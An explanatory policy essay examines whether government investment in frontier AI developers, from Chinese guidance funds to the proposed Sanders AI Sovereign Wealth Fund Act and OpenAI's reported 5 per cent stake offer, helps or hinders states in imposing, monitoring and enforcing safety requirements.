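# Does state investment make frontier AI easier or harder to steer toward safety?

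## How governments put money into AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The developers of these models need large sums for chips, electricity and staff well before they turn a profit. Privately financed developers raise this money mainly from founders, other companies, private funds or stock markets. Others get some of what they need through state-directed investment, in which a government that wants a strong AI industry at home buys shares in developers, lends them money or provides computing power, or presses banks and companies to do so.

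Governments also have reasons to hold developers back. A powerful model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, so a government may want the developer to test for such dangers, or to postpone or cancel a release. People disagree about whether funding a developer makes it easier or harder for a government to secure these precautions. Much depends on how the government provides the money, and the best place to study this is China, where state funds run to trillions of yuan.

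### One yuan on its way to a company

China's main instrument is the guidance fund, a government investment fund that draws in other capital and invests in sectors the state has chosen. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) explain that a ministry, province or city usually creates the fund, sets a fundraising target, pays part of it from its budget and seeks the rest elsewhere. Most funds aim to raise 70 to 80 per cent from outside investors, and the sponsor may offer to absorb these investors' losses to attract them. Guidance funds are commonly limited partnerships, like private equity funds worldwide, in which a general partner picks the investments and runs the fund while limited partners put in money without managing it.

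Chinese officials call the outside money "social capital", but it often isn't private. Many of the limited partners that Luong and colleagues found were state-owned enterprises and state-run banks.

China's national venture capital guidance fund, which the state planning agency and the finance ministry launched on 26 December 2025, invests in companies through two layers of smaller funds. The central government put in 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), according to Ouyang's *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (2025). The money goes first to three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the southern Greater Bay Area. The regional funds then invest in sub-funds, which typically have a private venture capital manager and buy shares in companies. Officials want more than 600 sub-funds, with an average size of at most 1 billion yuan, and no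 regional fund may be the largest investor in any of them. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) adds that at least 70 per cent of the capital should reach seed-stage and early-stage firms and that the fund has a 20-year life.

Other investors add money at each layer. Yicai Global's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* reported that planners want the central government's original 100 billion yuan to become part of a total of 1 trillion, so central money would make up a tenth. If a sub-fund with that mix buys a tenth of a start-up, the central government has a 1 per cent economic interest in the start-up, and a manager two layers below it holds the votes. Shanghai's money is diluted less. In January 2026 the city's industry funds picked 17 sub-funds from 53 applicants, six of them for AI. Shanghai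 Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) puts the investment at 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the combined fund size of 22.89 billion.

The rules that the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued for government guidance funds let government departments monitor where the money goes, track progress and appoint observers. Under the rules, sub-funds should generally invest directly in companies, because too many layers of funds can defeat the policy's purpose. This arrangement is fairly hands-off on paper, but practice can differ. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees, reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that guidance fund managers are often much more hands-on than Western limited partners, and that some veto or select companies themselves. A small formal share is therefore weak evidence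 of small influence, and that influence may come from city officials whose priorities differ from Beijing's.

### The other instruments

A **direct stake** is a simpler arrangement in which the government, or a company or fund it owns, buys shares in the developer and gets votes in proportion to them, plus any rights it negotiates. Guidance funds that invest without sub-funds also hold direct stakes, usually non-controlling ones, as Caixin Global (2020) noted.

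A **golden share** is a small or special shareholding that carries a veto or a board right out of proportion to its size. The British government made golden shares famous in the 1980s, when it sold state companies but kept the power to block their takeover. A golden share's powers cover only the decisions listed in the company's articles. A government with a veto over foreign buyers could not use it to stop the release of a dangerous model unless the articles also covered releases.

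**Directed credit** is bank lending that a government steers toward chosen sectors or firms by order, target or subsidy. For example, a central bank can lend cheaply to commercial banks on condition that they lend the money on to technology companies. China's science ministry, its central bank and six other departments issued a joint policy in 2025 to speed up this kind of technology finance, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). A lender gets no vote in the company, and its bargaining power is greatest before it pays out the loan and when the borrower needs to renew it.

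**Subsidised computing power** comes as time on a state-supported data centre below the market price, cloud computing vouchers, or cheap electricity. Because computing power is supplied continuously, a government can cut it off in the middle of a project, which it cannot do with money the developer has already spent. The operator of the machines can also see roughly how much computing power a customer is using, so it learns more about a training run than most shareholders do.

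A **sovereign wealth fund** invests a state's savings, such as Norway's oil revenue, usually with financial return as its main goal. It often buys abroad, so its government may own part of a developer it has no power to legislate over. Any influence the government has must then come through the shares.

Private investors also influence the developers they fund. A founder who funds the company keeps the votes. A corporate investor, such as a cloud provider, may want the developer as a customer. Venture capital funds invest in stages, often take board seats, and need a sale or stock-market listing before the fund's term ends. Listed companies answer to many shareholders and have to publish their accounts. None of these investors has a public duty to prevent harm, though some may care about it. A government that wants something from a privately funded lab has to use law, purchasing or persuasion.

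In China, state-funded and privately funded developers can be hard to tell apart. A start-up's shareholders may all be private venture funds that get most of their money from state banks and city governments.

### How much money, and what the totals leave out

The usual headline figure for Chinese guidance funds is 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in capital committed by the end of 2024. Wang, who takes the figure from the research firm Zero2IPO, explains that it is the total registered capital of 2,178 funds. Registered capital is the amount investors have promised. They may not have paid it in, and the fund may not have invested what they did pay. The total also includes vehicles for infrastructure partnerships. Without those, the commitment falls to 6.44 trillion yuan, against a fundraising target of 10.39 trillion. Luong and colleagues report an earlier shortfall in early 2020,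 when guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of an 11 trillion yuan target, and much of the money raised never reached a project.

Adding state funds together can count the same money twice. In January 2025, Ma and Tan (2025) reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry and finance ministries had jointly founded a 13-year, 60.06 billion yuan fund dedicated to AI. Its sole limited partner, which supplied 60 billion yuan, is the third phase of the national semiconductor fund, or "Big Fund" (zhangxinyue, 2025). That third phase had itself raised 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, state-owned banks and investment firms with local government ties (Fortune, 2024). Listing 344 billion yuan for chips and another 60 billion for AI would therefore count the 60 billion twice.

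Only some of this money is for AI. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research brief, puts a decade of investment by Chinese government venture funds at $912 billion, with 23 per cent going to AI-related firms. That 23 per cent was spread across 1.4 million firms, an average of roughly $150,000 each, so the vast majority must be businesses that will never train a large model. The aggregate figures don't show whether frontier developers received a large or trivial share of the money.

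More recent counts suggest that the system has stopped growing, at least among funds of funds, which invest through other funds. *中国母基金“半年报”出炉* (姚, 2026) reports on a half-yearly survey that found 346 guidance funds of this type managing 3.05 trillion yuan in mid-2026. The whole fund-of-funds sector, including private funds, had shrunk by 12.56 per cent in six months. The survey covers only funds of funds, so the gap between its total and the 7.7 trillion yuan does not measure a decline.

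State-affiliated investors' share of committed capital in Chinese private equity rose from just under 79 per cent in 2021 to more than 90 per cent in 2025, according to Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). The figures come from the data company Zerone. Its own publication, 执中's *领投未来* (2025), explains that it counts the sums institutional limited partners pledge to funds, so the 90 per cent doesn't mean that the state owns that share of China's technology start-ups or runs the funds.

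The state's share is lower when measured by who manages the funds. State-backed managers handled 71 per cent of the market's capital in the first half of 2026, although they made up only a little over a third of managers, according to Zero2IPO figures in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026). Their share of capital was 60.5 per cent at the end of 2019, according to TechNode (2020).

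### Why foreign and private investors left

The state's share has risen partly because foreign investors have left. Before 2018 foreign venture capital was a major source of money for Chinese technology, and firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs helped fund the first internet giants. Deals that included foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang, who attributes the fall to rising tension between the United States and China. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum firms. The order took effect only in January 2025, but by then many international investors had split off their Chinese arms, cut them back or left China. Dollar funds fell from nearly 14 per cent of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1 per cent by early 2025.

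Chinese private investors faced problems caused partly by themselves and partly by Beijing. New asset management rules in 2018 restricted the wealth products that had been the largest domestic source of private funding. In 2021 regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, then acted against other internet firms. A cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi ended with its departure from the New York Stock Exchange. Other Chinese companies risked being removed under American law because of a dispute about audits. Investors who could no longer count on a New York listing had one less way to get their money back, and by 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade.

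The Chinese state was already the biggest investor in the market before foreign investors left. TechNode reports that new state-backed firms managed around 59 per cent of new money in the market as early as 2014. Beijing had been building its position for years, and the foreign withdrawal enlarged it.

Regulation now also favors state-backed fund managers. Yue reports that in June 2026 no private equity or venture capital manager registered with the industry association, the first such month in the system's 12 years. Under new rules, local authorities assess a prospective manager before it can set up as a business. They want to know who its investors will be, but the investors are waiting to see whether it gets approval. A team with a state-owned parent avoids this problem because it already has capital. Some foreign money is returning through partnerships with the state. Yicai Global's *VC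 Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* describes a Shanghai firm, backed by General Electric and Samsung among others, that agreed in November 2026 to plan yuan funds with two local development zones.

### What steering toward safety would take

A safety requirement obliges a developer to test, report on, secure, delay or withhold a model because of the harm it could do. Getting the developer to comply takes three separate abilities.

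A government might want a developer to check, before every release, whether its model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The government must be able to **impose** this requirement by statute, licence, contract or shareholder vote. It must be able to **see** whether the developer ran the tests properly and reported the results truthfully, which requires access to records and people who understand them. It must also be able to **enforce** the requirement when a test goes badly and holding the model back would lose the developer months of work and a good deal of revenue.

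A government can have any one of these without the others. A legislature can impose a duty that no inspector is competent to check, and a state investor with a single board seat might see a great deal but lose every vote. Any instrument can be assessed by whether it creates a leverage point, meaning a place where an outsider can do at least one of the three. A government can already legislate for a lab on its territory, whoever owns it, so state money matters to safety only for what it adds to or takes away from the government's existing powers.

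State investment could make frontier AI easier or harder to steer toward safety in three ways. One is by changing **which developers grow**. Public money can sustain a firm that private investors would have dropped, or draw many new firms into the field. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, by Wang's count, and government signals and local funds had encouraged the rush to build them. Dozens of developers are harder for a regulator to watch than three. A state could also use the same money to favour careful firms, if its funds selected for carefulness.

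Funding instruments also differ in **who controls** the votes, vetoes, board seats and renewal dates that come with them. That person may be a safety official, a finance official or a venture capitalist who wants to sell their stake.

The last is **the state's own motives**. According to Xinhua, a finance ministry official described the 2025 national fund as in effect an "angel investor" that absorbs early-stage risk. A government in that position loses money when a developer stalls, which gives it a motive to approve a release too easily. But it also takes the blame if the model does serious damage. The motive to avoid delays may also predate the investment. The General Office of the State Council tells government venture funds to pursue technological self-reliance, and a state willing to spend trillions of yuan on that goal might be just as impatient with safety delays if it had never bought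 a share.

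## The case that public ownership makes safety easier to require

Supporters of public ownership think the executives of a few companies shouldn't be the ones who decide when a frontier model is ready. A government that objects to a release now has to point to a law it would break. If the government owned the company, it could object from inside, before the release and without waiting for a new law. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argued for public ownership in a June 2026 New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He fears that AI smarter than humans could come to act independently, with catastrophic results, and he wants the government to have enough votes and board seats to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that the public needs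 to be able to "stand up and say no". Most of his argument concerns jobs and the distribution of wealth, but the government could use the same power to block a dangerous model.

### Half of every class of shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It went to the Finance Committee the same day, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since. Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

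The bill would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued stock, until the government holds 50 per cent of every class of shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue 100 more to the Treasury. Its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Founders often keep control through special shares with extra votes, and because the tax covers every class, the government would get as many of those as the founders have. Later share issues would trigger the tax again, keeping the government's stake at 50 per cent.

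The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A large model is one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that this would include Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI business. Because the threshold is based on sales, a developer could train a dangerous model and stay outside the scheme until its sales reached the threshold.

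A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would vote the shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The sponsor's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, promises a member with "AI safety expertise". The bill itself asks only for experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, which a former product manager at a lab would have. (She would need to have left the industry two years earlier.)

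The commission would also put as many of its own representatives on each company's board as its shares allow. These representatives would have to advance five goals, which the bill does not rank: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

### A failed safety test reaches the board

Suppose a developer's own tests find that a new model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and the chief executive wants to release it next month anyway. The bill does not forbid the release or require safety tests, and it gives the commission no express veto over releases. The commission could act only through its votes and its directors.

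The directors would first have to learn that a model had failed a test. They can ask management for test results, but they have to know there is something to ask about, and the bill would not require anyone at the company to report a failure. They would then have to get the release decision onto the board's agenda, because boards usually leave product releases to executives. A careful commission would address both problems in advance by getting each board to adopt a standing rule that the company can't release a model above a certain capability until the directors have seen the test results and approved the release.

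Adopting that rule takes a majority, and half the shares may not produce one. In a listed company where many small shareholders never vote, a holder of half the votes could normally elect most of the board. In a closely held developer, where the founders and their backers all vote, the government could only tie with them. A tied board couldn't adopt the standing rule, and without it a motion to stop a release would fail and the release would go ahead. A tie would stop the release only if the board had already adopted the rule, because the release would then need approval. The bill gives the government one way to get more than half the shares, since it sets the penalty for underpaying the tax as though the rate were 60 per cent.

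If the government's directors won the vote, the other shareholders would have little recourse. Directors normally owe their duties to the company, and might be sued for giving up a profitable release for the public's sake. The bill makes public safety a proper purpose for the government's representatives even where it "conflicts with the financial interests of the company". It also shields the board's decision from challenge, which would protect private directors who sided with them. Reason objects that a business acting against its own financial interests can hardly stay profitable, and that the fund would then fail. That objection would be fair if the commission did this every month, but weaker if it delayed a release once or twice a year.

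An executive who defied the board by releasing the model could lose her job, but the commission has no power to fine the company. If she had published the model's weights for anyone to download, firing her would not undo the release.

The commission could do the most for safety by using its half of every lab to hold them all to the same test, because a developer will resist a delay that its rivals don't share. But one clause of the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that has "the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. A common release standard would delay several rival products at once, so a company that disliked the standard could argue that the clause prohibits it. The drafters could fix this with an exception for safety. American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that directors with identical goals will coordinate anyway and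 that nobody could enforce the ban.

### What a contract leaves out

Congress could ban the release of models that fail a safety test, which would be simpler than acquiring half an industry. The best argument for ownership over such a law comes from economics. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor, using prisons as their main example. They noted that a regulation can be treated as a kind of contract, so the argument extends to private companies that a government regulates.

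Ownership matters because contracts leave gaps, and the owner has the right to decide what happens in them. If a contract could describe everything the government wanted, ownership wouldn't matter, since a contractor and a public employee would both do what it specified.

In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Society's benefit from the service and the manager's cost of providing it are

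B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

where c(e) is the money saved by cost-cutting, b(e) is the damage the cuts do to quality, and β(i) is the net gain from improvements. Neither kind of change breaches the contract, and no court could measure either one.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and she keeps all the savings and bears none of the damage to quality. To improve quality, she has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the two sides split the gain evenly. A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so any damage to quality reduces the gain the two sides share. He is also easier to replace. Here λ is the fraction of an idea's value that the government would lose by replacing him, so λ = 1 means he is indispensable. The table shows how much of each effect the decision-maker takes into account.

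| Decision-maker | Savings from a cut | Damage from a cut | Gain from an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private owner | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Public manager | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

Suppose a lab could save $10 million by shortening its safety tests, but the added risk would cost the public $9 million. A private owner would gain the full $10 million. A public manager with λ = 0.6 would gain 30 per cent of the $1 million net benefit, or $300,000, and so might not shorten the tests. If either of them invented a safeguard worth $10 million to the public, the private owner would get $5 million and the public manager $3 million.

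Private owners therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little. Public managers do too little of both, and they improve quality even less than private owners unless λ is 1, meaning the manager is indispensable. Public ownership is better if the damage from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or the public manager is close to indispensable.

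Hart and colleagues admitted that the evidence from prisons was thin. In Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the state's evaluators thought differences in reporting might partly explain the higher number. The gaps in the contracts are easier to document. The industry's accreditation standards ran to 463 items, but many only required a prison to have a written policy on a subject, without specifying its contents. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide what it contains has the same gap.

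### How well AI fits the theory

The quality of safety testing seems impossible to specify fully in a contract. A government can require a developer to test whether a model helps with pathogens, but it would find it much harder to specify how much effort the testers must make, or what they should do about an odd result that no one anticipated. Developers also have a strong incentive to cut back on testing, because each week of it delays sales.

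Hart and colleagues assumed that a cost cut never does more harm than the money it saves, though they mentioned that one could analyse the other case. If an AI lab saved $10 million on testing and contributed to an epidemic, the harm could far exceed the savings. Allowing for harm on that scale would strengthen the case for public ownership.

AI fits the theoretical case for public ownership least well on innovation. The theory favours public ownership only if improvements don't matter or public managers are very hard to replace, and improvements in AI plainly matter. Shleifer (1998), in *State versus Private Ownership*, goes further and prefers private ownership wherever the incentive to innovate must be strong. People who want frontier AI to slow down may welcome a weaker incentive to invent new capabilities, but they should worry that public ownership also weakens the incentive to invent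 better safeguards.

But that warning may be weaker for safeguards. The private owner in the theory earns half the value of an improvement because the government is her customer and pays for it. AI developers sell mainly to businesses and consumers, who will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes but have little reason to pay extra for one that protects strangers from a pathogen. If nobody pays for a safeguard, the private owner gains only by avoiding lawsuits and damage to her reputation, which is worth well under half of the safeguard's value. A public manager could then have the stronger incentive to develop it. Competition between labs doesn't solve this, since it rewards only the qualities that customers can see and care about.

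Hart and colleagues also thought that private firms should build weapons but that the armed forces should stay public. They favored private weapons makers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because new designs are so valuable. But a government that suspects a general of treason can fire him at once, while one that had contracted out its nuclear arsenal would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and "this might be too late". Whether frontier AI is more like a weapon or an army depends on how good safety tests become. If a few reliable tests could certify a model as safe, an ordinary law could require them, and the government would gain little by owning the lab. Today's tests are imperfect, which makes an owner's power to act on a suspicion more valuable.

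In the theory, a public owner decides everything the contract leaves open. Under the Sanders bill, the government would own only half, so it couldn't do this when the board is tied, and the private shareholders would still want the savings. The argument supports full public ownership better than it supports a 50 per cent stake.

### Patience and a seat inside

Supporters make two further arguments. The first is that a government can wait for a return on its investment. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that researchers founded OpenAI and Anthropic because they distrusted corporate AI, and that market incentives then turned the companies into guardians of investor value. A frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears,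 so a three-month delay for safety can use up much of the time in which it earns money. An owner with no plan to sell could absorb that loss more easily than a venture fund that has to return money to its investors.

The senator's fund would have no deadline for selling its shares, but it would need cash for annual payouts, and a commission under pressure to fund them would not be very patient. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises a payout of 5 per cent a year, which is about $1,000 a person, or $350 billion in total. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but conceded that many AI firms make no profit. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would collect the same dividend on their half.

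The argument that public ownership gives the state inside information is stronger. A regulator sees what the law requires a company to submit, often after the company has made its plans. A director reads the board papers, hears about a release months ahead, and can ask the head of safety whether she agrees with it. A director might therefore notice a lab quietly shortening its tests, the kind of cost-cutting within the rules that Hart and colleagues worried about.

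A director still needs help to understand what she reads. The commission could hire technical staff, but the bill caps their pay at a federal executive rate, far below what frontier labs offer. The bill also has no provision for directors to share test results with a safety regulator, and directors normally have to keep board papers confidential, so the commission might know about a danger but have no clear authority to tell the agency best able to judge it.

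### Building a public lab, or taking one over

Nathan Sanders and Schneier agree with the senator's aims but prefer a different kind of public ownership. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (June 2026), they argued that a government holding shares in AI companies would come to want what the other shareholders want. They proposed taxing the companies to share the wealth and setting up an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models. Private developers would have to match these models to win business, much as a public health insurer puts pressure on private ones.

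Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but rate it far higher on transparency and compliance with European law. A model like Apertus could show private labs that careful documentation is affordable, and it would give a government staff who know how to train and test models. But it would not let the government stop other developers from releasing theirs. The most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the strongest models, which for now belong to private labs.

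By August, Schneier and Sanders wanted the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decided that the companies couldn't make money. Congress would oversee their research as it oversees the national laboratories, public bodies would run their data centres like water or electricity utilities, and staff would move to civil service pay. The United States has taken over a communications industry before. As Gioino (2026) recalls in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, President Wilson put the telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office from June 1918 to July 1919.

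The two essays conflict less than they seem to. In June, Schneier and Sanders objected to the government becoming one shareholder among many in a company run for profit, and a nationalised lab would have no other shareholders to please. Nationalisation would also come much closer than the Sanders bill to public ownership as Hart and colleagues' theory describes it. The government could order another month of testing or refuse to start a training run. Schneier and Sanders propose limiting training according to its costs and benefits to the public, though mostly with energy and waste in mind. They regard artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal and say little about withholding dangerous models.

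Under their condition, the government would take over only after investors had given up, so it would have no ownership powers during the years when money was plentiful and the labs were competing hardest. The pay cut would also drive away some researchers. Being hard to replace gives a public manager a better incentive to innovate only if he stays.

### Who would hold the votes

All of these proposals assume that the people who cast the public's votes want safety. To protect them from political pressure, the senator's bill would give commissioners five-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after he introduced it, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a protection in those same words for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss them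 at will because they exercise executive power.

The ruling might not apply to a commission that only votes shares. In a companion case the Court kept the Federal Reserve's removal protection, and according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the limits of the exceptions are unclear. But the Court relied on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the founding, and a new office inside the Treasury has no such history. A president could probably replace the commissioners, and would then effectively control half the votes in every large American AI company.

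That might help safety or badly damage it. A president alarmed by a failed test could stop the release within days, while one who thought the country was losing a race with China could use the same votes to remove a chief executive who wanted to wait. The bill's list of goals wouldn't prevent this, since a commission could defend a hurried release as good for solvency, or even for public safety if it believed a foreign rival would otherwise get there first. Hart and colleagues first assumed an official who wants what society wants. When they relaxed that assumption, they found that corruption in awarding contracts strengthens the case for keeping a service public, while patronage, in which politicians use public bodies to reward their supporters, strengthens the case for private provision. A president with a say over half the AI industry's jobs and contracts would have a lot of patronage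 to give out.

Another limit is that the case for this bill doesn't fully extend to other state investments. Directors under the bill could put public safety ahead of profit because Congress would have changed their legal duties, which buying shares doesn't do. If the government instead negotiated a stake, as President Trump has discussed for AI companies, its directors would normally owe the company the same duties as the other directors. They could still vote to delay a dangerous model on the ground that a catastrophe would ruin the company. That vote would be harder to justify if the likely victims were strangers and the company could expect to survive the lawsuits.

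## The case that a shareholder state becomes a weaker regulator

In late June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model. A week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Critics of state ownership think a government can't regulate a developer properly while owning part of it. Delaying a model costs the developer money, and a government with shares in it would bear some of the loss.

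### From a wealth fund to a 5 per cent offer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). The company published a paper proposing a version of it in April 2026. The paper called for a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Semafor adds that the fund would hold donated equity and pay the returns directly to citizens.

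Senator Sanders proposed a 50 per cent stake on 1 June. The next day Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for the government to evaluate frontier models before release. According to Fortune (2026), he had backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier. Transformer's weekly briefing, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, covered both the order and the talks about a government stake. The government was setting up reviews of these companies' models while it considered becoming a shareholder.

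Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June and told reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) reports his remarks and mentions stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. He also hoped to make AI more popular, saying that if Americans shared in its success, "they're going to like it better".

The request to hold back GPT-5.6 came about three weeks later. *The Shareholder's Brake*, in the newsletter scenarica, reports that the model had crossed OpenAI's own high-risk threshold for cyber capability and that the company released it to around twenty vetted partners while the government reviewed it. The 5 per cent offer followed. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Altman wanted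 every leading American lab to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

Altman had been making this pitch for more than a year, so the offer wasn't simply a response to the delay. But he raised the stake with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, among others, according to Tom's Hardware, and he also dealt with both of them over the release of GPT-5.6. Altman said on 9 July that OpenAI made "many changes" during the release talks, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials*).

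No other lab publicly took up the idea. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part. Trump said in June that he had "spoken to all of them", but in July Reuters reported that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议美政府持股引发关注 Anthropic被曝尚未进行类似讨论* (2026). Scenarica says that Anthropic refused to discuss equity and instead proposed a "digital dividend" funded by a tax on the AI sector.

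A person familiar with the OpenAI talks called them "very preliminary" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A fund for the whole industry would probably need an act of Congress. According to American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest, when to sell and what to do with the proceeds. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. No agreement was public as of early December 2026.

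### Objections from free-market critics

Many of the sharpest objections have come from people who want less government in general. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns, and that a procurement office may favour that company over its competitors. A president could also press the company to serve his political goals and say he was protecting the public's investment. They doubt that any company's decision to give the government shares could be voluntary in the ordinary sense, because the government also decides on its contracts, antitrust cases and data centre rules.

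Their example of political pressure is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet Pentagon demands, which Scenarica says concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. Votes on Anthropic's board would have helped the government weaken a safeguard that the company was defending. The example also shows that a government can press a company hard without owning a stake in it.

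Huddleston and DeHaven favour light regulation of AI, so a hesitant regulator shouldn't trouble them much. Their warning matters more to people who want both strict safety rules and public ownership.

American Action Forum expects companies to lobby through the government's seats on their boards. A developer could use that access to argue for regulations that keep new competitors out. Businesses might choose an AI supplier for its White House connections. The government would also face pressure to invest more public money in its companies, whether they were succeeding or failing. A licensing rule might help safety by keeping out a careless newcomer, but one written with the incumbents' help would probably require only what they already do.

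David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warns of nearly the opposite problem, a "corporate-government fusion" in which the state uses AI to spy on Americans, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. Such a government would have too much power over developers, whereas the conflict-of-interest argument is that a government would be too reluctant to use its power. Both could happen at the same company. A state could make a lab censor its chatbot and still let it release a model that helps people break into power grids, because the release would make money.

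### A delay that costs $17 billion

Suppose a safety agency delays OpenAI's next model and the company loses 2 per cent of its $852 billion value, or about $17 billion. A government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose about $0.85 billion. With 50 per cent, as under the Sanders bill, it would lose about $8.5 billion.

The government would also lose tax revenue, even if it owned no shares. The federal tax on company profits is 21 per cent. If a company's value is what its future after-tax profits are worth today, a $17 billion fall in value means about $21.6 billion less in pre-tax profit and $4.5 billion less in tax. The government's existing interest is therefore more than five times what a 5 per cent stake would add. The government already gets 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A 5 per cent stake would raise this to about 25 cents, and a 50 per cent stake to about 60 cents.

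Now suppose the delay gives testers time to fix a flaw, which cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 3 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile because it avoids $30 billion in expected harm and loses $21.6 billion in profit. That holds whoever owns the shares, because ownership changes only who bears the loss. The stake can lead officials to the wrong decision only if they care more about government revenue than about harm to the public. The last column of the table shows what share of the expected harm such officials would have to count before they approved the delay.

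| Government's stake | Loss on shares | Lost tax | Total loss to government | Share of harm officials must count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 15% |
| 5% | $0.85 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.4 billion | 18% |
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $13.0 billion | 43% |

A 5 per cent stake would change the decision only for officials who count between 15 and 18 per cent of the harm. A 50 per cent stake would also sway officials who take the danger fairly seriously. On these numbers, the conflict of interest is a strong objection to the Sanders bill and a weak one to Altman's offer.

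The tax comparison is imperfect. OpenAI loses money, and companies can usually set past losses against later profits, so the tax may arrive late and come to less than 21 per cent. A falling share price is also public within minutes, whereas nobody announces the future tax lost to a delay. A small stake might therefore influence officials more than its size suggests.

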